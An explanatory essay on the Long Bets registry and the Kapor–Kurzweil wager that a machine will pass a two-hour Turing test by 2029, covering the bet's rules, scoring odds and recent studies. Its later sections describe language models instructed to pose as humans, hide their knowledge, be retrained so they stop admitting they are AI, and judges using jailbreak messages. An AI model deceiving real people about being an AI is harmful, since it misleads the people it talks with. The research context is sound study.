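# Long Bets and public wagers on AI, from Kapor and Kurzweil onward

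## How Long Bets works and why few people use it

Long Bets is a public registry of long-term predictions and wagers on them. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, launched it in 2002. The registry's first wager is about artificial intelligence. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, bet that one would. Each man staked $10,000, and the money goes to charity. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Bet 1* (2002), the full $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

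Alan Turing, a British mathematician, proposed the test in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the machine. If the judge cannot tell, the machine passes. Kapor and Kurzweil needed a contest with a definite result, so they agreed on their own rules, set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

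### Where the idea came from

Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, started Long Bets with Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*. Kelly had already made a long bet in 1995, while interviewing Kirkpatrick Sale, a self-described neo-Luddite who expected civilisation to collapse. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How Warren Buffett Won His Multi-Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly pulled out a cheque for $1,000 and asked Sale to bet on that view. Sale agreed. He would win only if there was a global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and continent-scale environmental disasters, all by 2020. *Wired* introduced Long Bets to its readers in *Wanna Bet?*, a feature by Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002). In it, Kelly wrote that the wager had forced both men to refine their beliefs, because their reputations now depended on the outcome.

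Kelly and Brand also admired the economist Julian Simon's 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. They did, and Kelly credited that one small wager with casting doubt on the whole idea of resource scarcity. This gives the bet too much weight, because Ehrlich would have won the same bet in later decades, as the Long Now Foundation concedes. A wager settles only what happened between two dates, so losing one does not necessarily disprove the theory behind it.

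Brand proposed the plan to the foundation's board in an email in May 2001. Two acquaintances had nearly bet that day on how soon electric cars would become the norm. Brand suggested that Long Now could have held their stakes, let the money earn interest and contacted them when the date arrived. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, helped pay for the launch.

The founders complained that hardly anyone goes back to check a forecast, and that people remember the few that came true. They thought a real name, a written argument and some money would make a forecaster more careful, and a permanent page would make the forecast harder to forget. Baer and colleagues described a further ambition, to learn from the whole collection what kinds of claim are easiest to forecast and what kinds of people are most often right. Although one good bet is enough to hold two people to their word, finding out who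 forecasts well takes a great many, and Long Bets has had trouble attracting them.

### From prediction to payment

Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a predictor pays $50 to publish a prediction, sets an end date at least two years away, and writes an argument for why the subject matters and why the prediction will come true. The foundation has to approve the text. Anyone may then challenge the prediction with a counter-argument, and it becomes a bet once the predictor accepts the challenger and the two agree on a sum. Each side stakes at least $200, with the $50 fee counting towards the predictor's share. The minimum was $1,000 at launch, and an early Long Now Foundation home page announced the reduction. Business Insider's *Warren Buffett gambled on our future online and won $2 million* (2022) gives the same fee, minimum stake and minimum term as the rules.

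The odds are always even, so both sides stake the same sum and one of them wins all of it. Such a bet attracts only people who think their side has more than a 50% chance of winning. The foundation defends the restriction by saying that "odds-making is for gamblers" and that an all-or-nothing result pushes bettors to write clear terms. But the restriction also means that many real disagreements cannot become bets. If one person gives an event a 40% chance and another gives it 60%, both will gladly bet at even odds. If one gives it 50% and the other is certain, they disagree more, but the first has no reason to bet.

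Bettors donate their stakes to the foundation upfront, and the donation is tax-deductible. They do this because of American law against private gambling, which is also why the winner never receives anything personally. The foundation pools the stakes in the Farsight Fund, which is invested in a mutual fund, according to the rules. It takes half the growth to run the service and leaves the other half with the stakes.

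At the end date, the bettors can settle the bet by agreeing on who won. If they disagree, or if one of them has died, the foundation decides. It then pays the stakes and the remaining growth to the winner's charity, although it cannot legally promise to do so because the money has belonged to it since the day of the bet. The first winner was the actor Ted Danson, who bet in 2002 that the Boston Red Sox would win baseball's World Series before the American men's soccer team won the World Cup. The Red Sox won in 2004. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) reported three more judgments, on the Russian software industry, how far Americans drive, and how the United States elects its president.

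In the best-known settled bet, Warren Buffett predicted that a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies would beat a selection of funds of hedge funds, after fees, over the ten years from January 2008. Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners took the other side. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett Wins Million Dollar Long Bet*, the index fund returned 7.1% a year and Protégé's choices averaged 2.2%, and $2.2 million went to Buffett's charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha. Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008) repeats *Fortune*'s report that Buffett put his chance of winning at 60% and Protégé put its own at 85%.

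### The price of locking money away

Does a bet of this kind raise more for charity than ordinary giving? Gwern Branwen, an essayist with a long record of published forecasts, worked through the question in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* (2017). A donor can stake a sum on Long Bets, or can put the same sum into shares and give the proceeds away on the date when the bet would have ended. Branwen assumed that the foundation's fund grows by 3% a year, which he thought optimistic, and that shares grow by 7%. After *t* years a winner's charity receives both stakes with their growth, or 2 × 1.03^t for every unit that the winner put in. A loser's charity receives nothing. If *p* is the chance of winning, the bet beats investing and giving later only when

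2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

The doubling on the left side of the formula happens once, while the gap between amounts growing at 3% and 7% widens every year. The table shows the results for several terms.

| Term of the bet | Chance of winning needed | Paid to a winner's charity, per unit staked | Same unit held in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 2.12 | 1.14 |
| 5 years | 60% | 2.32 | 1.40 |
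| 10 years | 73% | 2.69 | 1.97 |
| 18 years | 99% | 3.40 | 3.38 |
| 27 years | none is enough | 4.44 | 6.21 |

If a bet lasts more than about 18 years, even a bettor who is certain to win would do better to invest the money instead. The Kapor–Kurzweil bet runs for 27 years. On these assumptions, the winner's $10,000 will bring the chosen charity about $44,000 in 2029, compared with about $62,000 if the winner had bought shares in 2002 and donated them at the end.

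The result depends heavily on the 3% return. The software engineer Jeff Kaufman made a similar calculation in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), but assumed that the fund earns 7% and that the foundation keeps half the growth. After t years, the winner's charity then receives 1 + 1.07^t for each unit staked, which is always more than the shares alone would yield. A ten-year bet needs a 66% chance of winning and a 27-year bet needs 86%. The 18-year ceiling therefore comes from the cautious fund, and the foundation could remove it by holding shares. The foundation would still take a large cut, which Kaufman put in *Long Term Bets* at 41% of the final pot for a 30-year bet, given 2% inflation and a real return of 4%. He suggested that a trusted friend could hold and invest the money for free. Both calculations value a loss at zero, which is too low for a bettor who thinks the opponent's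 charity also does some good.

Commercial prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also struggle with distant dates. The two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on open positions. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated the effect with language models as the traders. When the event was two years away, the traders put 17% of their wealth into the market without interest and 62% with it, not far below the 75% they put in when the event was four days away. Prices were only slightly less accurate for distant events, so in the simulation locking up money mainly reduced trading. The effect may be less neat among human traders, but its direction is discouraging for Long Bets, which pays its bettors nothing and asks them to wait for decades.

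### Few takers

In February 2017 Branwen counted 29 bets on the site, nine of them finished. Only about ten dated from after 2005, fewer than one a year. Excluding Buffett's, the stakes on the open bets totaled $41,800. The site also listed about 207 predictions without a challenger, and among those whose dates had passed, false ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. Branwen took this as proof of overconfidence. It is some evidence of that, but these predictors had risked only the $50 fee, so we can infer little from the count about people who go on to bet.

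Predictors may refuse a bet, which makes it hard to challenge even the many weak predictions on Long Bets. Jess Riedel complained about this in a comment on Econlib's *A Betting Arena* (2010), noting that some predictions stood on the site although they were almost certainly wrong. Branwen had the same problem in the spring of 2017, when he set aside $1,200, with a malaria charity as the beneficiary, and offered to bet against four predictions. One was that people would be able to teleport books and clothing by 2020. One predictor began to negotiate, but few or none of Branwen's offers became bets.

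Branwen concluded that the foundation should wind Long Bets down. Wagers can influence a debate only if people make them before the event, so a shortage of bets in one decade reduces accountability in the next, and later interest cannot make up for it. The site also uses staff time that its fees do not cover. Closing it would be easy because the foundation could pay out the bets that already had a clear winner, pass the other stakes to the charities the bettors had named, and keep the pages as an archive. If the foundation chose to repair the site thoroughly instead, Branwen wanted it to allow uneven odds, invest in a worldwide share index, reject vague predictions and perhaps collect the predictor's minimum stake in advance, so that predictors would gain nothing by backing out.

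The programmer who first built the site has answered this kind of criticism in a discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level*. He argued that Buffett had no need to maximize a donation and got "a clear, visible test of contrasting views", which the press followed for ten years. Buffett's own estimate of his odds supports this. On Branwen's assumptions, a ten-year bet needs a 73% chance of winning to be an efficient way to give. Buffett and Protégé kept their stakes out of the Farsight Fund and bought Treasury bonds that promised 4.56% a year, which lowers the figure to about 63%. Buffett thought his chance was 60%, so by his own estimate the bet was a slightly inefficient way to give to Girls Inc. Kapor and Kurzweil, with a 27-year term, can hardly have been after the best return either.

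On publicity, Branwen replies that reporters came for Buffett's name and the size of the sum, and that the other bets received little attention. That seems right, but Kelly had claimed another benefit for the Sale bet, that opponents who must agree on exact terms end up thinking more clearly. The best evidence for this comes from outside Long Bets. In 2018 *AI Magazine*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, began a column called AI Bookie that invited researchers to make scientific bets with each other. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker (who worked at the Long Now Foundation) ran the column. After three years, they reported that each bet had taken several months to write, and that the work had often changed the disagreement and eventually the positions of the people involved.

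The editors obtained three such bets, all by what they called "direct, in-person arm twisting", and one of the editors was a bettor in the first. Almost all their colleagues praised the idea but sent in nothing. The editors also published ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, and nobody offered to bet against any of them. Welty and colleagues blamed the even chance of being wrong in public, the lack of career credit for a published bet, and scientists' lack of training in finding points of real disagreement. None of these reasons concerns financial returns. A researcher needed only a statement, a side and up to 500 words of reasons to enter. A better fund would remove one deterrent from Long Bets, but the column's record suggests that bets would still be scarce.

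People are more willing to forecast when they don't need an opponent. Barnett (2020) turned the Kapor–Kurzweil bet into a Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Users of the Metaculus website enter probabilities and stake no money, and 525 people have answered the question. They can also change their answers as the evidence changes, which Kapor could not do on Long Bets. He told Kelly in 2008 that he would double, triple or quadruple his stake, but the bet on the site is still for $10,000 a side.

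## How the 2029 Turing test is to be run and judged

Kurzweil prepared the detailed terms of the bet in consultation with Kapor, and they took months to agree on them. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, recalled that even "machine" and "human" were hard to define. Turing had said little about how to run his test, such as how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be. The bettors settled some of these details in 2002 and left the rest to a committee.

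The detailed terms give Kurzweil until the end of 2029, although Kapor's prediction begins "By 2029", which could mean before that year starts. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the deadline; otherwise, Kapor wins. Under the Long Now Foundation's general rules, a living winner may send the money to a charity other than the one named in the bet.

### The committee and the sessions

The Turing Test Committee has three members. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If either bettor is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation fills his seat and must make its best efforts to find someone who represents his views as published with the bet. The foundation also picks the third member if the first two cannot agree. That person should be able to represent a "middle ground" position.

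The committee chooses the judges and the human foils, the people the judges interview alongside the machine. It also specifies the equipment, writes everyone's instructions and sets up checks against cheating. *A Wager on the Turing Test* makes preventing cheating its main goal.

The general rules are harder to alter. Kapor and Kurzweil can change them by agreement, and the committee can do so only if one or both of them are unavailable. Even then, a change needs one of four grounds:

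- the rules are inconsistent
- they conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine
- they are unfair
- nobody could feasibly carry them out

While Kapor and Kurzweil are both available, either can block a change to the rules. If one of them is unavailable, the committee has a lot of freedom, because people can disagree at length about what is unfair or what Turing intended.

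Testing takes place in sessions of at least three trials, each a full round of interviews and votes. Kurzweil or his designee, any other committee member, or the foundation may call a session, and whoever calls it selects or provides the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 must also pay for it or raise the money. The foundation can decline to run more than two early sessions if it finds the administrative burden excessive. The caller does not have to pay for the final session, but the terms do not specify who does.

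Kurzweil needs only one success before the deadline, so an early failure would cost him only the price of the session. The limit on early sessions therefore protects Kapor as well as the foundation's staff.

A test that someone else organizes does not count by itself. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning. He replied that this was premature because the conversations had lasted only five minutes, and naive judges are easy to fool in so short a time. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard should the Turing test be* pointed out that the bet calls for two-hour interviews. Kurzweil turned down a claim in his own favor, which is reassuring because much of the procedure depends on the bettors' good faith.

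### Who counts as a human, and what counts as a computer

Committee members, judges and foils must all be "Humans", which the rules define as biological persons, in the 2001 sense of the term, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines. The ban covers internal aids such as neural implants and external ones such as a separate computer. Genetic engineering must not have raised their abilities beyond the human level of 2001.

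A "Computer" is any nonbiological intelligence, including hardware and software. It may contain an artificial emulation of neurons, but no biological neurons and no biological person. This prevents anyone from winning the bet with a hidden typist or brain tissue connected to a chip.

The bettors wrote these definitions with future implants and engineered brains in mind, but read literally, the clause on external computers also makes anyone who thinks with the help of a search engine or chatbot an enhanced human. By 2029 it may be hard to find seven or more educated adults who don't use such help. The sensible reading is that nobody may use it during the test. The committee could put that in its instructions, or the bettors could amend the definition on the grounds that it is infeasible.

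### One trial

Each trial has three judges, three foils and one computer. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation. Every judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session of three trials therefore takes at least 72 hours of interviews.

The participants exchange only typed messages, as in the instant messaging of 2001. The foils are told to respond in as human a way as possible, and the computer tries to do the same. The candidates don't have to tell the truth, and any of them may invent a life story.

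After the interviews, each judge marks every candidate as human or machine. The judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if it meets both of these conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges mark it as human.
2. Its median rank, meaning the middle one of its three ranks, equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two foils.

A computer can fool every judge and still fail. Suppose all three judges decide that foil C is the machine and rank the candidates in the same order:

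| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer meets the first condition with all three votes. But its median rank of 2 is higher than only one foil's, so it fails the second condition and the trial. If two of the judges had swapped their rankings of the computer and foil B, the computer's median would have risen to 3 and it would have passed.

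The result therefore depends on who the three human foils are. The second condition would be much harder to meet against lively, talkative foils than against people who dislike typing. The rules require that the foils be Humans whom the judges do not know, and otherwise leave the choice to the committee's best judgment.

### What a perfect imitation would score

Imagine a computer that the judges cannot tell from a person at all, so that they can only guess. If each judge marks one of the four candidates at random as the machine, the computer has a 3/4 chance of escaping each judge's suspicion. The probability that it escapes at least two of the three is

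3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 27/32

or about 84%.

The second condition is harder. If the judges rank at random, the computer is as likely as any foil to finish in the upper half of the four. Ties count in its favor, so it will succeed in at least half of trials, but not all, because it will sometimes finish in the lower half.

The exact figure is 9/16, or about 56%. The computer has a median of 3 or 4 half the time. It then always meets the condition, because a median of 4 takes two of the three top ranks and so only one candidate can have it. A median of 1 always fails, because only one candidate can have it and every foil's median is then higher. A median of 2 is enough only when at least two foils have medians of 2 or below, which adds 1/16.

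If each judge marks the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, a computer that meets the second condition also meets the first. Its median rank must be at least 2, so at least two judges ranked it above last place and marked it as human. A real person in the computer's place would have a 9/16 chance of passing the whole trial, and so would fail about 44% of the time.

The rules don't require judges to mark exactly one candidate as a machine. If suspicious judges each marked two of the four at random, a perfect imitation would meet even the first condition only half the time. The committee will have to address this in the judges' instructions.

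In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil described the bet's rules as much more difficult than other versions of the test. The rules are harder, but part of the difficulty comes from the scoring and would remain no matter how good the machine was. Another part comes from the need to imitate human limits. Kurzweil wrote that a machine that solved any math problem instantly would give itself away, so a successful one would have to appear much less capable than it was.

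### Combining the trials

A session has at least three trials, but the rules contain no method for combining their results. Both conditions apply to a single trial, so one reading is that a computer needs to pass only one. But it is hard to see why the bettors would then have required at least three. They may have meant that it must pass a majority, or all of the trials.

The table shows how much this matters. The first column of results is for the perfect imitation. The second is for a weaker machine that each judge ranks last half the time, twice as often as expected by chance, and otherwise places at random. Both columns assume that judges mark the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine and that the trials are independent.

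| What counts as success | Perfect imitation | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a single trial | 56% | 30% |
| Passing at least one of three | 92% | 66% |
| Passing at least two of three | 59% | 22% |
| Passing all three | 18% | 3% |

If one pass is enough, the weaker machine wins the bet for Kurzweil in about two sessions out of three, although the judges can often spot it. If the computer has to pass every trial, even a perfect imitation usually loses. Requiring a majority of passes separates the two machines best, but the perfect imitation still fails in 41% of sessions. The committee may hold more than three trials, which would make a single pass more likely and passing every trial nearly impossible. It would need new judges or foils to keep the trials independent, because people who had already met the machine might recognize its style.

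Where the general rules don't settle a question, the committee must take guidance from Turing's 1950 paper. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) quotes the relevant passage, in which Turing expected that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, pointed out that this was a prediction, not Turing's condition for passing. Turing's paper therefore doesn't provide a pass mark or a way to combine the results of separate trials.

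Both bettors also wanted a more capable judge than Turing's average interrogator. In his published argument, Kapor imagines "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil's argument depends on the judge being competent. But the rules require only that the committee use its best judgment in choosing three Humans as judges. It could appoint AI researchers or people who know nothing about the subject. The choice might decide the bet, because a judge who knows where chatbots tend to go wrong can spend two hours looking for those mistakes.

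### If there is no machine, or no agreement

No company has to enter a computer, and few may want to build one to pass as a person. But whoever calls a session may select an existing computer, so a general-purpose model instructed to act like a person could be enough if its owner allows that use. A trader commenting on *AGI When?*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, therefore went too far in arguing that nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, and so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules.

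If no suitable machine appears by the end of 2029, Kapor wins by default, whatever computers can do by then. Kurzweil could object that this result defeats Turing's intent, which is one of the four grounds for changing the rules. But he would need Kapor's consent to change them, as long as Kapor is available. Kapor could also end the bet by conceding without a test.

The committee also has to decide how to resolve its deadlocks. Its three members could vote, but the terms do not make a majority decision binding, and they include no fallback if the members cannot agree on a deadlock procedure. The dispute would then probably go to the Long Now Foundation, like any other disputed bet on the site. It is unclear whether the foundation could overrule a verdict the committee had already reached.

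The Long Now Foundation's *Mitchell Kapor* page and an older foundation page about him both list Kapor as an emeritus member of its board of directors. Kurzweil still has considerable protection against favoritism. He or his designee sits on the committee, and the third member needs his side's approval unless the two sides fail to agree. The committee, not the foundation, picks the judges and foils. The foundation also has no financial reason to prefer either man, since its share of the growth is the same whoever wins.

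Kurzweil's position would be weakest if he were unavailable and had not named a designee. The foundation, whose board once included Kapor, would then appoint Kurzweil's representative. If that person and Kapor could not agree on a third member, the foundation would appoint that member too, and so would have chosen two of the three. It would still have to represent Kurzweil's published views and find a middle ground, but it would also judge whether it had done so. Kurzweil can avoid this problem by naming a designee in advance.

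## Who would win: the two arguments and the evidence since 2002

Kapor and Kurzweil each wrote an essay for the bet's page on Long Bets. Much of their disagreement was about how a machine could learn what people know. Kurzweil thought it could learn a great deal of this by reading, while Kapor thought the most important part was not in books.

### Kapor's case

Kapor began his essay, published by the Long Now Foundation, by noting that a judge may ask about art, science, personal history and social life, and about odd analogies between them. He accepted that a computer might one day get a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both test recall of facts. He thought passing for a person would take much more, because people have bodies, emotions that shape what they can think, and an awareness of themselves, and they talk about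 all of this with each other. A computer has had none of these experiences, so Kapor expected a smart judge to expose it by asking about them.

Kurzweil wanted to educate his machine with scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn about physical and emotional life is tacit and never written down. He therefore expected the judge to identify the machine by its lack of this knowledge, which it could not get from books.

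Kapor also distrusted the field's record. In the 1980s investors put money into expert systems, programs that were supposed to match human specialists but turned out to work only in narrow domains. People had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and Kapor thought the comparison with a computer would date just as badly.

### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. On hardware he relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his theory that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself increases. He estimated the brain's capacity from the number of neurons, the connections each one has, and how often each connection operates:

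10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 operations per second = 2 × 10^16 operations per second

He expected conventional silicon circuits to reach this rate before 2020. In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he showed a chart on which a recent Nvidia chip performs about half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. At that price, enough chips to match his estimate of the brain's calculation rate would cost about $40,000.

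Kurzweil thought software would be harder than hardware, and he proposed to develop it by reverse engineering the brain. By his account, scientists in 2002 had already done this for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the connections between neurons. He calculated that the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, far too little to describe 100 trillion connections, so the brain must organize itself as it learns. A machine built on the same principles could do this much faster, and engineers would not have to specify each connection. Once it had mastered basic language, it would read all of human literature and millions of websites.

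Kurzweil answered Kapor's objections in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (April 2002). He agreed that expert systems had failed but said that future machines would recognize patterns instead of applying rules, and that they would have real or virtual bodies. On consciousness, he argued that the Turing test measures performance, so to pass, a machine needs only to talk about itself and others as a conscious person would.

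Kurzweil called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines with bodies would learn by dealing with people and by watching them interact in virtual reality. He also conceded that an invented life story is harder to defend than a real one, so a machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass for one. He was betting that a machine would be that intelligent.

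### Which reasons have held

Large language models now come closest to passing the Turing test. They learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and are then trained further with feedback. Kurzweil was right that a machine could get very far by reading, and Kapor underestimated how much of human experience people write down.

Kurzweil was wrong, however, about how machines would come to converse. Language models did not come from scanning brains, and they did not need bodies or virtual worlds. They learned language itself from text, whereas he had expected a machine to master language first and then read to extend its knowledge.

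Kurzweil's forecast of cheap computing held up best. He told TWiT that language models could not have appeared without it. He was also right that pattern recognition would succeed where expert systems had failed. Kapor's doubts about reverse engineering the brain were reasonable, but they did not decide the matter because developers found a way to do without it.

### What happened in the tests

Kurzweil rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test in 2014, when it persuaded 33% of the judges that it was human. The organizers counted more than 30% as a pass, based on Turing's prediction about five-minute conversations. The chatbot played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. Kurzweil published a transcript to show how weak the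 chatbot was, and the Long Now Foundation reported that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes in total, and then chose which was the person. The judges and the people they chatted with were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They played 1,023 games. Some of the models received a persona, a prompt to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

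Critics could object that five minutes is too short for a test, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Both experiments included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as possible. They put judges and foils in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and set no time limit. Each judge took part once and stopped when ready to decide. Judges identified the machine in 36 of the 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo.

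| Test | Time | Machine | Judges who took it for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading, 2014 | 5 minutes | Eugene Goostman | 33% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| | | LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| | | LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| | | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| | | ELIZA | 23% |
| | | GPT-4o without persona | 21% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
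| | | LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| | | ELIZA | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, average 14 minutes | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% |

In the experiments since 2014, a judge who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed with.

Turing had proposed a different standard, which was whether judges would be any better at telling a machine from a woman than at telling a man pretending to be a woman from a real one. Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game with a man and a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges identified them correctly. Their machine fails by Turing's standard as clearly as it does when compared with chance.

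The judges' questions in the five-minute games bear on Kapor's argument. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen attribute this to the models' training text, which is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A lack of knowledge, which Kapor had expected to expose the machine, was one of the better signs that a candidate was human.

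But these judges didn't question their partners very hard, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. LLaMa-3.1 with its persona persuaded 45% of the undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life, and 65% of the Prolific participants. Some of the tacit knowledge Kapor described may be local, and a model's training data is less likely to cover a particular college's lunch spots than love.

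### Why the results differ

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes, but their data give this little support. Game length did not predict whether the judge was right, and every judge identified the machine in the few games that ended within five minutes. Their average game was also slightly shorter than the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed.

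The choice of model and prompt is a better explanation. The team used GPT-4-Turbo, released in 2023, because it cost less than GPT-4. They told it to write formally, answer in no more than two sentences and seldom ask a question back, but also to make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Jones and Bergen picked their persona after trying five prompts on seven models. When GPT-4o had only a minimal prompt, judges identified it 79% of the time, much closer to the 97% in New Zealand.

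The judges' circumstances may explain some of the remaining difference. A judge who can continue until satisfied has a better chance of identifying the machine than one whose time runs out, and people in a supervised room may concentrate more than people at home. Neither team tested the other's model under its own conditions, so we can't separate these causes completely.

### From 15 minutes to two hours

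In the longer of Jones and Bergen's experiments, the judge split 15 minutes between two candidates, or about seven and a half minutes each. The bet's two-hour interviews are 16 times as long.

LLaMa-3.1 is the only successful model that was tested in both experiments. Among Prolific participants, the share of judges it persuaded fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at 15. With about 150 games in each sample, that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, and the share falls by as much every time the interview triples in length, only about a third of judges would choose the model after two hours. This is a crude projection for a model from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

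A two-hour interview gives the judge more chances to find a contradiction in an invented life story. Kurzweil told TWiT that machines still had to get better at maintaining a consistent personality. But memory alone should not be a serious obstacle. Judges and candidates in the 15-minute games exchanged about 22 messages per conversation, and the software limited each message to 300 characters. Even at twice that pace, a two-hour interview would produce around 350 messages and fewer than 20,000 words, which fits in a current model's context window.

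Setting traps would probably help a judge detect the machine more than extra time would. Judges in the five-minute games were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions. Few of them did so, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The bet's committee could choose people who know these methods. Participants who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate than the rest, but this doesn't show how well a specialist would do with two hours to prepare traps. Jones and Bergen proposed tests of an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology as judges, rewards for correct answers and a chance to practice.

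### Too clever, too fast or too honest

A machine can also give itself away by answering too fast or knowing too much, so, as Kurzweil told TWiT, it "has to dumb itself down". Speed is easy to fix with software, and Jones and Bergen's delayed each reply according to its length. Temtsin and colleagues instead asked for a delay in the prompt, but a language model cannot delay its replies without help from the software around it. Hiding knowledge is harder because the machine has to seem ignorant of the right things. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. They needed instructions to do this, and did much worse when the prompt only told them to convince the judge.

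Jones and Bergen argue that a machine's success is still its own if people have to tell it how to behave, since every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behavior into a model. Whether they are right hardly matters for the bet, because the general rules do not forbid anyone from preparing the computer, and Kurzweil's side has a strong incentive to prepare it well.

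Many commercial models are trained to admit they are AI, but Kurzweil can avoid this practical problem too. Anyone can download LLaMa-3.1 and retrain it, so he does not need a company to build or lend him a deceptive machine. Using a model straight from a commercial service would be riskier, because it might stop pretending when a judge sincerely asks whether it is human.

If a machine loses because it is obviously too clever, Kurzweil might feel cheated. One trader on Manifold argued that Kapor would still deserve to win, because his essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person exactly. That seems right, because Kurzweil accepted in 2002 that the machine would need to be more intelligent than the people it imitated, and that intelligence includes knowing what to hide.

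### What the bettors and forecasters expect

Neither man appears to have conceded. Kurzweil told TWiT that there was "no reason" to change his date. He had expected about five years of disagreement over whether machines were passing the test. By his account that period has begun, and by 2029 everyone will agree that they pass. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that he still stood by his 2029 forecast. Two months later Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him as saying that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, but he did not claim in the article to have won the bet. Kapor was still confident when he spoke to Kelly in 2008, long before language models could hold a conversation.

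Forecasters have favored Kurzweil by very different margins. In October 2025 the estimate on Barnett's Metaculus question was 85%. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60% in July 2025. In November another Manifold page, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, showed two similar markets at 52% and 55%. All these figures predate the publication of the 15-minute results.

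The questions differ slightly. Manifold's resolves in Kurzweil's favor only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, which presumably could happen if Kapor conceded without a test. Under the title of Barnett's Metaculus question, an AI must "complete the Turing Test" in the bet, which, read literally, excludes a concession. This should make the Metaculus figure lower, if anything, so the wording does not explain the gap.

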